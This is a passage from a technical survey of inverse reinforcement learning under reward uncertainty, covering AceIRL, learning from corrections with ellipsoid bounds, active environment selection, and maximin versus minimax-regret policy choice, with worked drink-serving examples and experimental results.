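regret under the selected reward, in the estimated environment ≤ 10 × the current error

The error starts at H/10, so at first the set contains every policy. With 5 steps and an error of 0.1, AceIRL keeps policies that lose at most 1 out of a possible 5. It then looks for the exploration policy that would minimise the largest remaining error among the retained policies. This is a convex optimisation problem when written in terms of occupancy measures.

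AceIRL stops when four times the largest bound in the starting state is at most the target accuracy. The factor of 4 covers the errors in the values of two policies, the truly optimal one and the one the agent would use. Each value has one error from the estimated transitions and one from the estimated reward.

#### What the retained set contains

Lindner and colleagues call the retained policies "plausibly optimal", but the test uses only one reward, so the set may leave out policies that are optimal under other feasible rewards. Suppose the person takes drink A over drink B, the selected reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the current error is 0.05. AceIRL then drops any policy that serves B more than half the time. But a reward of 0.5 for each drink is also feasible, and always serving B is optimal under that reward.

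The proof for AceIRL shows only that the algorithm keeps the optimal policies of the true feasible reward that matches the selected one. The proof concludes that the optimal policy of any feasible reward stays in the set, but one step assumes that this reward is within the margin of the selected one, which the theory guarantees only if the two match.

This matters less in the source environment, where the retained set still includes the expert's own policy, than in a changed one.

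The factor of 10 also comes from the proof. Between one round and a later one, a policy's value under the estimated reward can change by up to four times the current error. The dropped policy and the policy that beat it can each change by this much, which accounts for eight of the ten. The other two come from errors in the estimated transitions. A policy that trailed by more than ten times the error therefore still trails under some reward in the later estimated set, but the proof doesn't guarantee this for every reward in that set.

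#### Results

In the worst case, AceIRL needs as many samples as its greedy version. Lindner and colleagues give a second bound that is meant to improve when the best action is clearly better than the others. It divides by the square of the smallest gap between the best action and any action, including the best action itself. That gap is zero, so the bound as written is infinite. The proof has the same problem because it requires the margin for the best action to be zero. The evidence that the full version improves on the greedy one therefore comes from the experiments.

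In these experiments, the agent had to find a policy with a normalised regret below 0.4, meaning that the policy's return fell short of the best policy's by less than 40% of the difference in return between the best and worst policies. The table gives the average number of samples over 50 random seeds.

| Environment | Episodes per round | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | AceIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
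| Four Paths | 50 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Four Paths | 200 | 17,840 | 52,000 | 16,160 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Double Chain | 200 | 23,640 | 37,200 | 20,400 |
| Random environments | 1 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
| Chain | 1 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 1 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

In Four Paths, the agent starts where four corridors meet, each ten states long, with a reward at the end of one of them. Moves fail with a different probability in each corridor. With 50 episodes per round, AceIRL needed 40% fewer samples than random exploration, while the greedy version needed more than random exploration. With 200 episodes per round, AceIRL's advantage over random exploration was within the standard errors. On the three small problems it made little or no difference.

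An agent with a simulator needed only about 1,900 samples in Four Paths, so having to walk to each state added many samples. The experiments took a policy that was optimal under one inferred reward and measured its regret under the true reward, but not its performance under the other rewards in the feasible set.

### Learning from corrections

AceIRL separates learning from acting. In the repeated inverse reinforcement learning of Amin and colleagues, the agent acts from the beginning and learns when a person corrects it. All tasks share a hidden reward, and each task adds a known reward of its own. For a self-driving car, the hidden reward might cover courtesy to other drivers, and one task's known reward might be for parking in a particular space. The environment can also differ between tasks.

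In each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy's regret is at most ε, the person accepts it and the agent learns nothing more. Otherwise the proposal counts as a mistake, and the person shows the agent the occupancy measure of an optimal policy. The aim is to limit the total number of mistakes, however many tasks there are.

The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains the hidden reward and plans as if the centre of the ellipsoid were correct. Let θ be the hidden reward, c the centre and R the known reward. Let x be the occupancy measure of the agent's policy and x* that of the person's. When the agent makes a mistake, we know two things:

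(θ + R) · (x* − x) > ε, because the person's policy is better by more than ε

(c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0, because the agent's policy is optimal for the centre

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the known reward and gives (θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε, so the hidden reward θ must lie on one side of a hyperplane through the centre c. The agent discards the other half of the ellipsoid and computes the smallest ellipsoid containing the remaining half.

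With d unknown entries in the reward, each correction reduces the volume of the ellipsoid by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). For d = 10, this is a reduction of at least 4.4%. No cut ever removes a reward whose entries are all within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume can't fall below a certain size. If each entry lies between −1 and 1, it follows that

number of mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) × log(4√d/ε)

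With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes, whether the agent faces ten thousand tasks or ten million.

The new ellipsoid is smaller than the old one but not contained in it. To enclose half of the old ellipsoid, it has to bulge out at the sides, which brings back some rewards that the agent had already excluded. A policy that was uniformly near-optimal before a correction may therefore not be afterwards. We could avoid this by also storing every cut, but that list grows with each mistake.

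The person's demonstration can be suboptimal. If it has a regret of t, it is still better than the agent's policy by more than ε − t. As long as t is below ε, the cut keeps the true reward, although the limit on the number of mistakes increases.

#### Who chooses the tasks

The bound above holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks. Amin and colleagues also proved that an adversary can force any agent to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × log(1/ε). In each task, the adversary asks about one entry of the reward and sets the known reward so that the answer depends on whether that entry is above or below the middle of its possible range. The agent is wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves the range of one entry. This lower bound is smaller than the ellipsoid bound by about a factor of d.

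An agent that chooses the tasks can do much better by running the binary search mentioned earlier on every state's hidden reward at once. It sets up an environment in which the person starts in a random state and can either stay there or move to a reference state whose reward is fixed at 0. The agent adds a known reward to each state's hidden reward, and the person's policy shows whether each sum is above or below 0. By adjusting the known rewards each time, the agent halves the range of possible values for every hidden reward with each demonstration. Seven demonstrations reduce the largest possible error from 1 to less than 0.01, however many states there are.

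In an intermediate case, the agent can choose the known reward but not the environment. It can identify the hidden reward only if the policies available in that environment have sufficiently different occupancy measures. If all policies visit the same states with the same frequencies, the person's behaviour can't reveal anything about the hidden reward.

When an adversary chooses the tasks, the agent may never learn the reward. It can still have low regret across all future tasks, but it has no guarantee for the next one. It acts on the policy that is optimal for the reward at the centre of the ellipsoid. This policy is plausibly optimal but may not be uniformly near-optimal. A more cautious agent could ask for a demonstration whenever it has no uniformly near-optimal policy. The mistake bound would not limit how often it asks, because a demonstration that agrees with its plan may not cut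 the ellipsoid in half.

#### Corrections from single trajectories

People usually demonstrate a single trajectory rather than a whole occupancy measure. In a second version of the protocol, the person watches the agent act, objects when it takes an action more than ε worse than the best one, and takes over from that state. A person who restarted from the beginning might never reach the state where the agent went wrong. They might also get less reward than the agent did, because the runs in which the person steps in are a biased sample of the agent's runs.

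One trajectory gives a noisy estimate of the person's policy, so the agent waits for a batch of mistakes before making each cut. Batching raises the bound on the number of mistakes to about d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

#### Later bounds

In a closely related problem, online inverse linear optimisation, the agent sees the person's choice after every task, and we add up its regret over T tasks. Earlier methods kept this total to about d × log T, but they slowed down as their list of stored constraints grew. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, 2025) gives a method that matches this bound, with an amount of computation per task that does not depend on T. If the person's own choices are suboptimal by a total of Δ, the bound grows by about √(Δ × d × log T).

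*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026) removed the dependence on T, so the bound on total regret is proportional to d however long the agent works. An earlier ellipsoid method also had a bound independent of T, but that bound grows exponentially with d × log d, according to *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026).

If the total regret is at most G, at most G/ε tasks can have a regret above ε. A total regret proportional to d therefore limits the number of mistakes to about d/ε. This bound is better than d² × log(d/ε) when there are many unknown weights, but worse when ε is very small. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) also cuts along the difference between the person's action and the agent's, and skips the update when the two actions are the same, because the regret is then zero.

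### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

A robotics lab can often change the friction or the position of objects easily, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues study this situation with a learner that picks an environment from a fixed list in each round and watches a soft-optimal demonstrator there. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the goal is a reward estimate that leads to low regret in every environment on the list.

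After k rounds, the true weights lie with high probability in the same kind of ellipsoid as for a single environment, with squared size β². Its matrix M is the sum of the information from every round. An environment provides more information about a direction in weight space when the demonstrator's behaviour in that environment depends more on that direction. The ellipsoid doesn't cover directions that no environment on the list reveals, but those directions don't affect behaviour in any of these environments.

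To choose the next environment, the learner computes each one's information gain. This is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the information the environment provides to the information collected so far. Villin and colleagues proved that

regret in an environment ≤ its information gain × β²

An environment with a high gain is both where the current estimate might do worst and where a new demonstration would help most.

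For example, suppose the information so far is 4 for travel time and 0.04 for comfort. One environment would add 1 for travel time and nothing for comfort, for a gain of 1/4 = 0.25. Another would add 0.1 for travel time and 0.02 for comfort, for a gain of 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. The learner chooses the second, although it provides less information in total. If β² = 0.01, the regret of the current estimate is at most 0.0025 in the first environment and 0.005 in the second.

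The bound also holds, up to a constant factor, for the other rewards in the ellipsoid, because they are all close enough to the estimate. So when every gain is small, the policy that is optimal for the estimate is near-optimal under all these rewards in each environment on the list. Regret here includes the bonus for acting unpredictably.

#### The warm-up and the 1/n rate

How much information an environment gives depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so the learner first visits all the environments in turn as a warm-up. Once its estimate of the weights is close enough to the truth, it can use the estimate to compute how much information each environment would give, and start choosing environments actively.

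After the warm-up, the largest regret across the listed environments falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. As in a single environment, the squared error in the weights falls at this rate, and regret is roughly proportional to it because the estimate's policy is already close to the best one. The rate doesn't depend on the number of listed environments. If the learner kept visiting them in turn, its guarantee would get worse as the list grew, since most of its demonstrations might come from environments that reveal nothing new.

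In an environment that isn't on the list, there is an additional error that more demonstrations can't remove. For example, the learner can't tell whether the person enjoys the walk to the kitchen unless the list includes a house where the kitchen is locked.

The proof requires a warm-up that is far too long to use. With the settings in the experiments (trajectories of 100 steps and a demonstrator who is only slightly random), the warm-up must collect more than 10¹² units of information in every direction, and each round provides at most 200,000. That would take millions of rounds, but the experiments had 100. Villin and colleagues instead set the warm-up to a third of the rounds and also tested a version with no warm-up.

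#### Up to five times fewer demonstrations

Active selection reduced the number of trajectories most in a set of 100 mazes with the same three goals but different walls. Without a warm-up, it needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case regret that visiting the mazes in turn reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories. The fivefold reduction came from the version without a warm-up, which the theory doesn't cover.

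The learner often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. Such mazes can still be informative, because in an open one the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good.

How much active selection helps depends on the list of environments. Active selection had no advantage in tests with ten environments that all revealed the same things about the reward. When the environments were all about equally different from one another, it visited them almost evenly, much like taking them in turn. It helped most when some environments were similar and others unusual. The table shows the worst regret across 1,000 new environments after 100 trajectories from such a list.

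| How the learner collected demonstrations | Worst regret in new environments |
|---|---|
| Active selection without a warm-up | 0.126 |
| Active selection with a warm-up | 0.136 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.196 |
| One environment only | 0.244 |

Choosing all the environments before seeing any demonstrations was nearly as good in this test, but in the mazes it did worse than visiting them in turn.

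The method relies on knowing how random the demonstrator is. If the assumed level is slightly wrong, the learned reward can still transfer, but the regret bound gains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. This term grows with the square of the relative error, so it is four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% error. The theory doesn't cover a demonstrator who never chooses at random, because the learner uses the frequency of worse actions to infer how much worse they are.

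## Choosing a policy when none is near-optimal under every reward

After seeing the person take A over B, the robot has no policy for serving B or C with a worst-case regret below 0.5. It still has to bring a drink. Three rules for choosing a policy are common:

- Maximin: find each policy's lowest value under any reward in the set, and choose the policy for which this is highest.
- Minimax regret: find each policy's largest regret under any reward in the set, and choose the policy for which this is smallest.
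- Best average: give every reward in the set a weight, and choose the policy with the lowest weighted average regret.

The weights usually come from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how likely we thought each reward was before seeing any demonstrations.

### The three rules applied to the drinks

If the robot serves B with probability p and C otherwise, its value is p × b + (1 − p) × c. The person's choice is consistent with any rewards a, b and c between 0 and 1 where a ≥ b.

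Under maximin, all policies tie. A reward of 0 for every drink fits the demonstrated choice and gives every policy a value of 0, the lowest possible. Excluding constant rewards doesn't help, because rewards of 1, 0 and 0 for A, B and C fit too.

If C is better, the robot's regret is p × (c − b), which is at most p. If B is better, its regret is (1 − p) × (b − c), which is at most 1 − p. The larger of p and 1 − p is smallest at p = 1/2, so under minimax regret the robot serves each drink half the time, and its worst-case regret is 1/2.

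To find the average regret, suppose all the triples that fit are equally likely. Low values of b are then more common than high ones, because more values of a lie above them, so the mean of b is 1/3. The mean of c is still 1/2. For a given b, serving C has an average regret of b²/2, since there is regret only when c is below b. The mean of b² is 1/6, so the average regret of serving C is 1/12. Serving B has an average regret of (1 − b)²/2 for a given b. The mean of (1 − b)² is 1/2, so the average regret of serving B is 1/4.

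| Policy | Lowest value | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve B | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Always serve C | 0 | 1 | 1/12 |
| Serve each half the time | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Always serving C, which is the better drink under two thirds of the rewards, gives the lowest average regret, but its largest regret is still 1. The equal mixture halves the largest regret but doubles the average regret.

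The mixture's regret of 1/2 is an expectation over the robot's random choice. Once the robot has chosen, the person gets one drink and may still lose 1. A robot that can't choose at random has a worst-case regret of 1 whichever drink it serves.

Minimising the average regret is the same as maximising the value under the average reward, because the best possible value under each reward doesn't depend on the robot's policy. In their work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli prove this for any weights. The average rewards here are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/2, so C beats B by 1/6, which is also the difference between 1/4 and 1/12.

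A robot could instead plan with one selected reward, as in the method of Kim and colleagues, which compares the demonstrator with a weak baseline. If the baseline chooses between A and B at random and the rewards must sum to 1, the method gives drink A a reward of 1 and drinks B and C rewards of 0. The robot would then have no reason to prefer B to C or C to B.

### When maximin and minimax regret disagree

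In *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) use maximin and illustrate it with a choice between two routes. An expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one reward and 70 under another. The bottom route earns 90 under both. If the expert may fall short of the best route by up to 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice.

A robot that must do at least as well as the expert under each reward has to take the top route, because the bottom one earns 10 less under the first reward. A maximin policy takes the bottom route, which raises the lowest total from 70 to 90. A minimax-regret policy takes the top route a third of the time, which reduces the worst-case regret to about 6.7, compared with 10 for always taking the bottom route.

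The two rules can differ much more than this. Suppose B is worth 0.1 under the first reward and 1 under the second, while C is worth 0.11 and 0.2. Maximin always serves C, since its lowest value is 0.11 and B's is 0.1. Compared with always serving B, this gains 0.01 under the first reward and loses 0.8 under the second. The minimax-regret policy serves B about 99% of the time.

Maximin gives most weight to rewards under which every policy has low value, even if the choice of policy hardly matters under those rewards. It also depends on constants added to the rewards, which behaviour cannot reveal. For example, if we add 0.5 to the value of both drinks under the first reward, every policy's regret stays the same, but the maximin policy now serves B about half the time instead of never.

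### Computing the minimax-regret policy

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe minimax regret as a game. The robot chooses a policy with occupancy measure f. An adversary then chooses a reward r from the set and a rival policy with occupancy measure g:

minimax regret = the minimum over f of the maximum over r and g of (the value of g under r − the value of f under r)

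This problem is easy to solve for a short list of rewards. We can compute the best possible value under each one, then use a single linear program to find the policy whose largest shortfall from these values is smallest. But the set of consistent rewards is infinite. Regret is convex in the reward, so we only need to check the corners of the set, though there may be too many to list. If 40 rewards can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the set has 2⁴⁰ corners, about 1.1 trillion, before we add any constraints from demonstrations.

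Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by using constraint generation, which builds up a short list of the rewards that matter:

- The master problem finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret δ over the rewards on the list.
- The subproblem finds the reward in the whole set under which this policy has the largest regret.
- If that regret equals δ, the policy is the minimax-regret policy. Otherwise, the new reward joins the list and the process repeats.

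In the drinks example, suppose the list starts empty and the robot's first policy is to serve B. The subproblem returns a reward with b = 0 and c = 1, under which the regret is p. With only this reward on the list, the master problem sets p = 0, so the robot always serves C. The subproblem then returns a reward with b = 1 and c = 0, under which the regret is 1 − p. With both rewards on the list, the master problem sets p = 1/2 and δ = 1/2. No reward in the set gives a regret above 1/2, so the process stops.

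We can also stop early. The value of δ is never above the true minimax regret, because the master problem considers only some of the adversary's options. The subproblem gives the current policy's worst-case regret, which is never below the minimax regret. In random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between these two bounds shrank very quickly at first.

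The master problem is an ordinary linear program, but the subproblem is slow because it involves choosing the reward and the rival policy together. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. They also tried letting these variables take fractional values, which is much faster and gave an average error in minimax regret of well under 10%. This approximation may miss the worst reward, so the regret it computes is only a lower bound. It can help find a good policy but can't guarantee that the policy's maximum regret is low.

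#### Nondominated policies

Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. One approach first lists the nondominated policies, which are the ones the adversary might use. A policy is nondominated if it is the best one under some reward in the set. Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, require it to be strictly better than every other policy under that reward, so a constant reward doesn't put every policy on the list.

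The adversary never needs a rival outside the list, because it always picks the best policy for its chosen reward. Given the list, we can solve the subproblem with one linear program per rival. The robot can also restrict itself to mixtures of policies on the list. For example, suppose the rewards of B and C always sum to 1, and a fourth drink, D, always has a reward of 0.4. D is never the best drink, and serving B and C half the time each gives an average reward of 0.5, which beats D under every reward.

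The difficulty is that the list of nondominated policies can be long. Each nondominated policy is best in some region of the reward set, and together these regions cover the set. Oh and Kim's algorithm starts in one region, finds its boundaries, and crosses them into neighbouring regions until it has visited them all. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, while the running time of an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier grew faster.

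In Oh and Kim's random environments with 5 actions, the number of nondominated policies grew quickly with the number of unknown parameters in the reward:

| States | Unknown reward parameters | Average number of nondominated policies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 |
| 32 | 3 | 716.4 |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252.2 |
| 64 | 4 | 10,696.8 |

The list is short compared with the roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ deterministic policies in an environment with 64 states and 5 actions. An approximate version, which follows random straight lines through the reward set, needed even fewer policies. In the largest environments, it used 842 policies on average and came within 1% of the minimax regret in about 33 seconds. These sizes are still far smaller than that of a reward with a separate unknown entry for every state and action.

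### Why maximin is easier

In maximin, the adversary chooses only a reward, not a rival policy. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so a linear program can find the worst reward. Methods that learn from human comparisons often use a related rule called pessimism.

Huang and colleagues proved that if we can find the best policy for any one reward in polynomial time, we can also find the maximin policy in polynomial time. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of features, with each weight between −1 and 1, and the expert's regret is at most a stated tolerance.

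To check whether some weights are consistent with the expert, the algorithm computes the best policy for those weights and rejects the weights if that policy beats the expert by more than the tolerance. Comparing the policy with the expert then gives a linear inequality that the rejected weights violate but all consistent weights satisfy. The ellipsoid method uses these inequalities to search the set of consistent weights without listing all its constraints. Each additional expert adds inequalities, even if the experts acted in different environments, as long as the features and weights are the same.

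The exact method is slow in practice, so Huang and colleagues also give an iterative one. In each round, the robot computes the best policy for the sum of all the weights the adversary has used so far, with some random noise added. The adversary chooses the consistent weights that are worst for the robot's policies so far, also with some noise. At the end, the robot picks one of its policies at random and follows it. After T rounds with k features, the lowest value of this mixture is within

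k² × (6 + 4√log(1/ξ)) / √T

of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − 2ξ. With 5 features and a probability of 90%, it takes about 104,000 rounds for the formula to guarantee an error of at most 1.

In one experiment, an expert crossed a 10 × 10 grid with four types of terrain. The robot then had to cross a 50 × 50 grid that also contained a fifth type. The demonstrations couldn't show how bad the fifth terrain was, and the maximin policy avoided it completely. A comparison policy that gave the fifth terrain a random weight crossed it.

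In another experiment, a robot had to balance a pole on a moving cart with an unfamiliar block on each side. It first learned from an expert who had seen only the left block and had moved away from it. The robot stayed in a narrow range between the blocks. After it also learned from a second expert, who had moved towards the right block, it used more of the space on that side. Demonstrations can therefore make a maximin policy less cautious, but the policy still avoids anything they don't cover, including things that might be good.

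#### Fewer questions with minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier compared the two rules in a setting where the robot starts with upper and lower bounds on each reward and can ask whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its range. One way to choose the question is to ask about the reward with the widest range. Another is to give more weight to rewards that matter to the current policy or, for minimax regret, to the adversary's rival policy.

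With the second strategy, minimax regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, for 50 unknown rewards. The policy was near-optimal under the true reward after fewer than 50 questions, but proving this took more questions. The ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width, so the robot can find an optimal policy while most of the reward remains uncertain. Asking about the widest range reduced the total width to 15.6% of the original over the same process, but lowered regret more slowly.

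Except in the first few rounds, minimax regret also did better than maximin on worst-case value, the measure that maximin is meant to maximize. It did better because it led to more useful questions. In a larger problem, the robot had to divide computing resources between two servers. On average, it asked about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs when using minimax regret and 68% when using maximin. The extra computation for minimax regret may be worthwhile if each question takes a person's time.

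### Preparing a few policies in advance

Sometimes the robot will learn more just before it acts, so it could prepare several policies in advance and choose among them then. If it prepares one policy that serves B and another that serves C, it only has to ask the person which they prefer to reduce its regret to zero.

*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose k policies for this purpose. It starts with a finite list of possible environments, which can differ in their rewards and transition probabilities. Someone identifies the true environment before the robot acts, and the robot uses the best of its k policies for that environment. The paper considers only deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. If a policy could also use memory, the robot could work out which environment it was in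 and switch behaviour, so one policy would amount to several.

Their algorithm, KAPS, sorts the environments into k groups and finds one policy for each group. It is guaranteed to find the best solution if it has enough time, because it rules out a partial solution only after proving that no completion of it could improve on the best solution found so far.

In all six types of problem tested, adding a second policy produced the largest reduction in regret. It eliminated regret in a power-management problem and in one about crossing a frozen lake. With a single policy and a five-minute limit, KAPS proved it had found the best solution in 9 of 13 cases, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method. Both methods found similarly good policies in many of the other cases.

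Lutz and colleagues proved that even the single-policy problem is NP-hard. Their proof turns a logical formula into a set of environments, one for each clause. Each state stands for a variable, and the two actions set it to true or false. A policy has zero regret in every environment exactly when its choices satisfy every clause. The environments have different transition probabilities, so the proof doesn't cover the case where only the reward is unknown, but Xu and Mannor's result does.

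### Measuring how much the demonstrations leave open

In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli extend the minimax approach to other uses of a learned reward. A use consists of a set of possible outputs and a loss that depends on the output and the true reward. For planning, the output is a policy and the loss is its regret. They choose the output whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest, and call that largest loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for this use.

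After the person takes A over B, the uninformativeness is 1/2 for choosing between B and C, but 0 for choosing between A and B. If the person always chooses optimally and then takes C over A, the uninformativeness for B and C also falls to 0. The measure therefore shows whether the robot has enough information for a particular task, even if it knows little about the reward as a whole. If the uninformativeness is too large, the robot needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

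If the output is a reward instead of a policy, the robust choice is the centre of the feasible set, meaning the reward whose largest distance to any reward in the set is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this centre may lie outside the set, so the robust choice may not explain the demonstrations.

#### Estimating the difference between two policies

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one given policy is than another, but doesn't choose a policy. For two fixed policies, the difference in value is linear in the reward, so Rob-ReL can find the smallest and largest differences over the feasible set by convex optimisation. The estimate is the midpoint of this range, so its error is guaranteed to be at most half the range's width.

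In the driving example with Alice, the advantage of always steering right could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimates it as the midpoint, (−0.62 + 1.02)/2 = 0.2, so the error is at most (1.02 + 0.62)/2 = 0.82. The true advantage was 0.39, so the actual error was 0.19. If we had used an arbitrary feasible reward, the error could have been as large as 1.64, because we might have predicted 1.02 when the true advantage was −0.62.

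The positive estimate doesn't show that steering right is better. If Alice's car had to use one of the two policies, minimax regret would choose right with probability 1.02/1.64, or about 62%. The car could then do worse than the better of the two policies by at most 0.39. (This happens to be about the same as the true difference in value.)

Rob-ReL can also work with estimated policies and transition probabilities, using an amount of data polynomial in the size of the problem. This guarantee requires at least one reward that satisfies every constraint with some slack ξ. The bound on the number of samples grows with 1/ξ², so reducing the slack from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by 100. If we assume that a demonstrator is exactly optimal, there is no slack, because regret can't be below zero. The guarantee therefore applies only if every demonstrator has a positive tolerance.

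### Training against an adversarial reward

The exact methods need a list of states or a small number of features. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use neural networks to look for a minimax-regret policy in larger environments. Their method, PAGAR, trains three networks:

- the protagonist, which is the policy the robot will use
- the antagonist, which is a rival policy trained to do as well as possible under the current reward
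- the reward, which changes to increase the antagonist's lead over the protagonist

In PAGAR, a penalty keeps the reward close to those that fit the demonstrations. Under any allowed reward, the best policy can beat the expert by at most a chosen tolerance. Each round updates the antagonist, then the protagonist, then the reward. This resembles the game between policy and reward in constraint generation, but PAGAR doesn't solve any step exactly or keep a list of earlier rewards. It gives no bound on the final policy's worst-case regret.

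#### Conditions for an acceptable policy

Zhou and Li require a policy only to be acceptable for the task, which is weaker than requiring near-optimality. They assume that acceptable policies exist, and call a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one. The candidate rewards may include both aligned and misaligned ones. Zhou and Li prove that the exact minimax-regret policy is acceptable if two conditions hold.

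Suppose the best total under each aligned reward is 10, acceptable policies earn at least 5, and policies that earn more than 9 are better for the task than all those that earn less. The first condition is that the range from 9 to 10 is narrower than the range from 5 to 9. The second is that the policy closest to the demonstrations has a regret of at most 1 under every aligned reward and less than 4 under every misaligned one.

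The minimax-regret policy then has a worst-case regret below 4, since its worst-case regret is at most that of the policy closest to the demonstrations. It earns more than 6 under every aligned reward, so it is acceptable. If the policy closest to the demonstrations has a regret of at most 1 under every candidate reward, the minimax-regret policy earns at least 9 under every aligned reward.

The second condition assumes that some policy has fairly low regret under every candidate reward. Zhou and Li consider it reasonable to expect this of the expert's policy. This holds in the source environment, where the tolerance limits the expert's regret, but the expert's policy may do badly in a changed environment. If no policy has low regret under every candidate reward, as with B and C, the theorem doesn't apply.

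#### Results in mazes and simulated robots

In two maze tasks, the agent could see only a small area in front of it, and the objects' positions changed between episodes. With 10 demonstrations, adding PAGAR to two standard imitation methods, GAIL and VAIL, produced good policies with less training. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, and VAIL is a variant that limits the information this network uses. PAGAR also improved on VAIL with only one demonstration.

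Zhou and Li then collected demonstrations in a maze with one barrier and trained the agents in mazes with two or three barriers, and in one with four rooms. PAGAR again did better than the standard methods. With simulated walking robots, it reached similar performance in fewer iterations. When the robots learned from a fixed dataset, adding PAGAR to a method called RECOIL raised the average score from 80.8 to 92.9 on one task and from 113.3 to 121 on another. On a third task, the average stayed at 108.4.

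These tests suggest that training against a range of rewards can help policies transfer, but they measured performance under the environment's usual reward, not the largest regret over the candidate rewards.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

In their work on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli object that worst-case methods can be too conservative. Minimax regret can also lead to odd policies. Suppose a person has chosen A over B and C over A, and may lose up to 0.1 on each choice. Always serving C has a worst-case regret of 0.2. The minimax-regret policy serves B one time in six because this lowers the worst-case regret to about 0.17, even though the person's choices suggest that C is better.

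They also object that the answer depends on the normalisation. Without normalisation, worst-case regret can be infinite, but it is unclear why we should limit each reward to a fixed range rather than choose some other bounded set. The table shows how the choice between B and C changes after the robot has seen the person choose A over B. The last column assumes that all allowed rewards consistent with that choice are equally likely.

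| Allowed rewards | Probability of serving B under minimax regret | Worst-case regret | Drink with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | C |
| Non-negative, with a sum of 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | C |
| A and B between 0 and 1, C between 0 and 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | B |

In the second row, B can be worth at most 1/2, because A must be worth at least as much and the rewards sum to 1. C can still be worth 1, so serving B is riskier than serving C. The opposite is true in the third row. The person's choice is the same in all three rows.

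The policy with the best average also changes in the third row, from C to B. Averaging therefore doesn't remove the problem, because the range of allowed rewards is now part of the prior.

#### Reward centroids

Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards within a fixed range as equally likely can favour some policies over others, even though it may seem neutral. Suppose a person in the hall can either leave the house or go to the kitchen, where they choose tea or coffee. Leaving ends the task, γ = 0.9, and the rewards for the four actions are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Before the robot has seen the person do anything, the probability that going to the kitchen is optimal is already about 62%, because the person can pick the better of two drinks there.

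To avoid this, Lazzati and Metelli limit the values V(s) and the penalties ζ(s, a) that generate a reward, instead of the reward itself. They also adjust the limits on V for each policy, so that every deterministic policy is optimal under an equal share of the rewards. The centroid is the average of the feasible rewards under this prior, and the robot plans with it as if it were the true reward.

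The centroid has a simple formula. Positive and negative values of V are equally likely, so they cancel out and leave only the average penalties. For an optimal demonstrator with a deterministic policy, after rescaling, the centroid gives

- 1 to the action the demonstrator takes in each state they visit
- 0 to the other actions in those states
- 1/A to every action in states they never visit, where A is the number of actions

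For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the centroid is the logarithm of each action's probability. For a Boltzmann demonstrator, it is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability to that of the most likely action.

These formulas don't require the transition probabilities of the source environment, so the robot can estimate the centroid from demonstrations alone. If an optimal demonstrator visits 20 states and each appears in at least 5% of trajectories, about 120 trajectories are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability.

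But when V cancels out, the centroid also loses any information about which places the person was trying to reach. For example, suppose the person walks from the hall to the kitchen to make tea. The centroid gives 1 to walking to the kitchen and 0 to walking to the study, where reading and napping each have a reward of 1/2. If someone then locks the kitchen, anyone who sets off for it ends up in the study. Under the centroid, setting off for the kitchen is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, and walking straight to the study is worth 0.45. The robot therefore heads for the locked kitchen, which is right if the person enjoys the walk but wrong if they only wanted the tea.

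With rewards between 0 and 1, setting off for the kitchen could be as much as 1 better or 0.9 worse than walking straight to the study. The minimax-regret policy sets off for the kitchen about 53% of the time. The centroid's policy always does, despite the possible loss of 0.9, because repeating the person's action is better on average under this prior.

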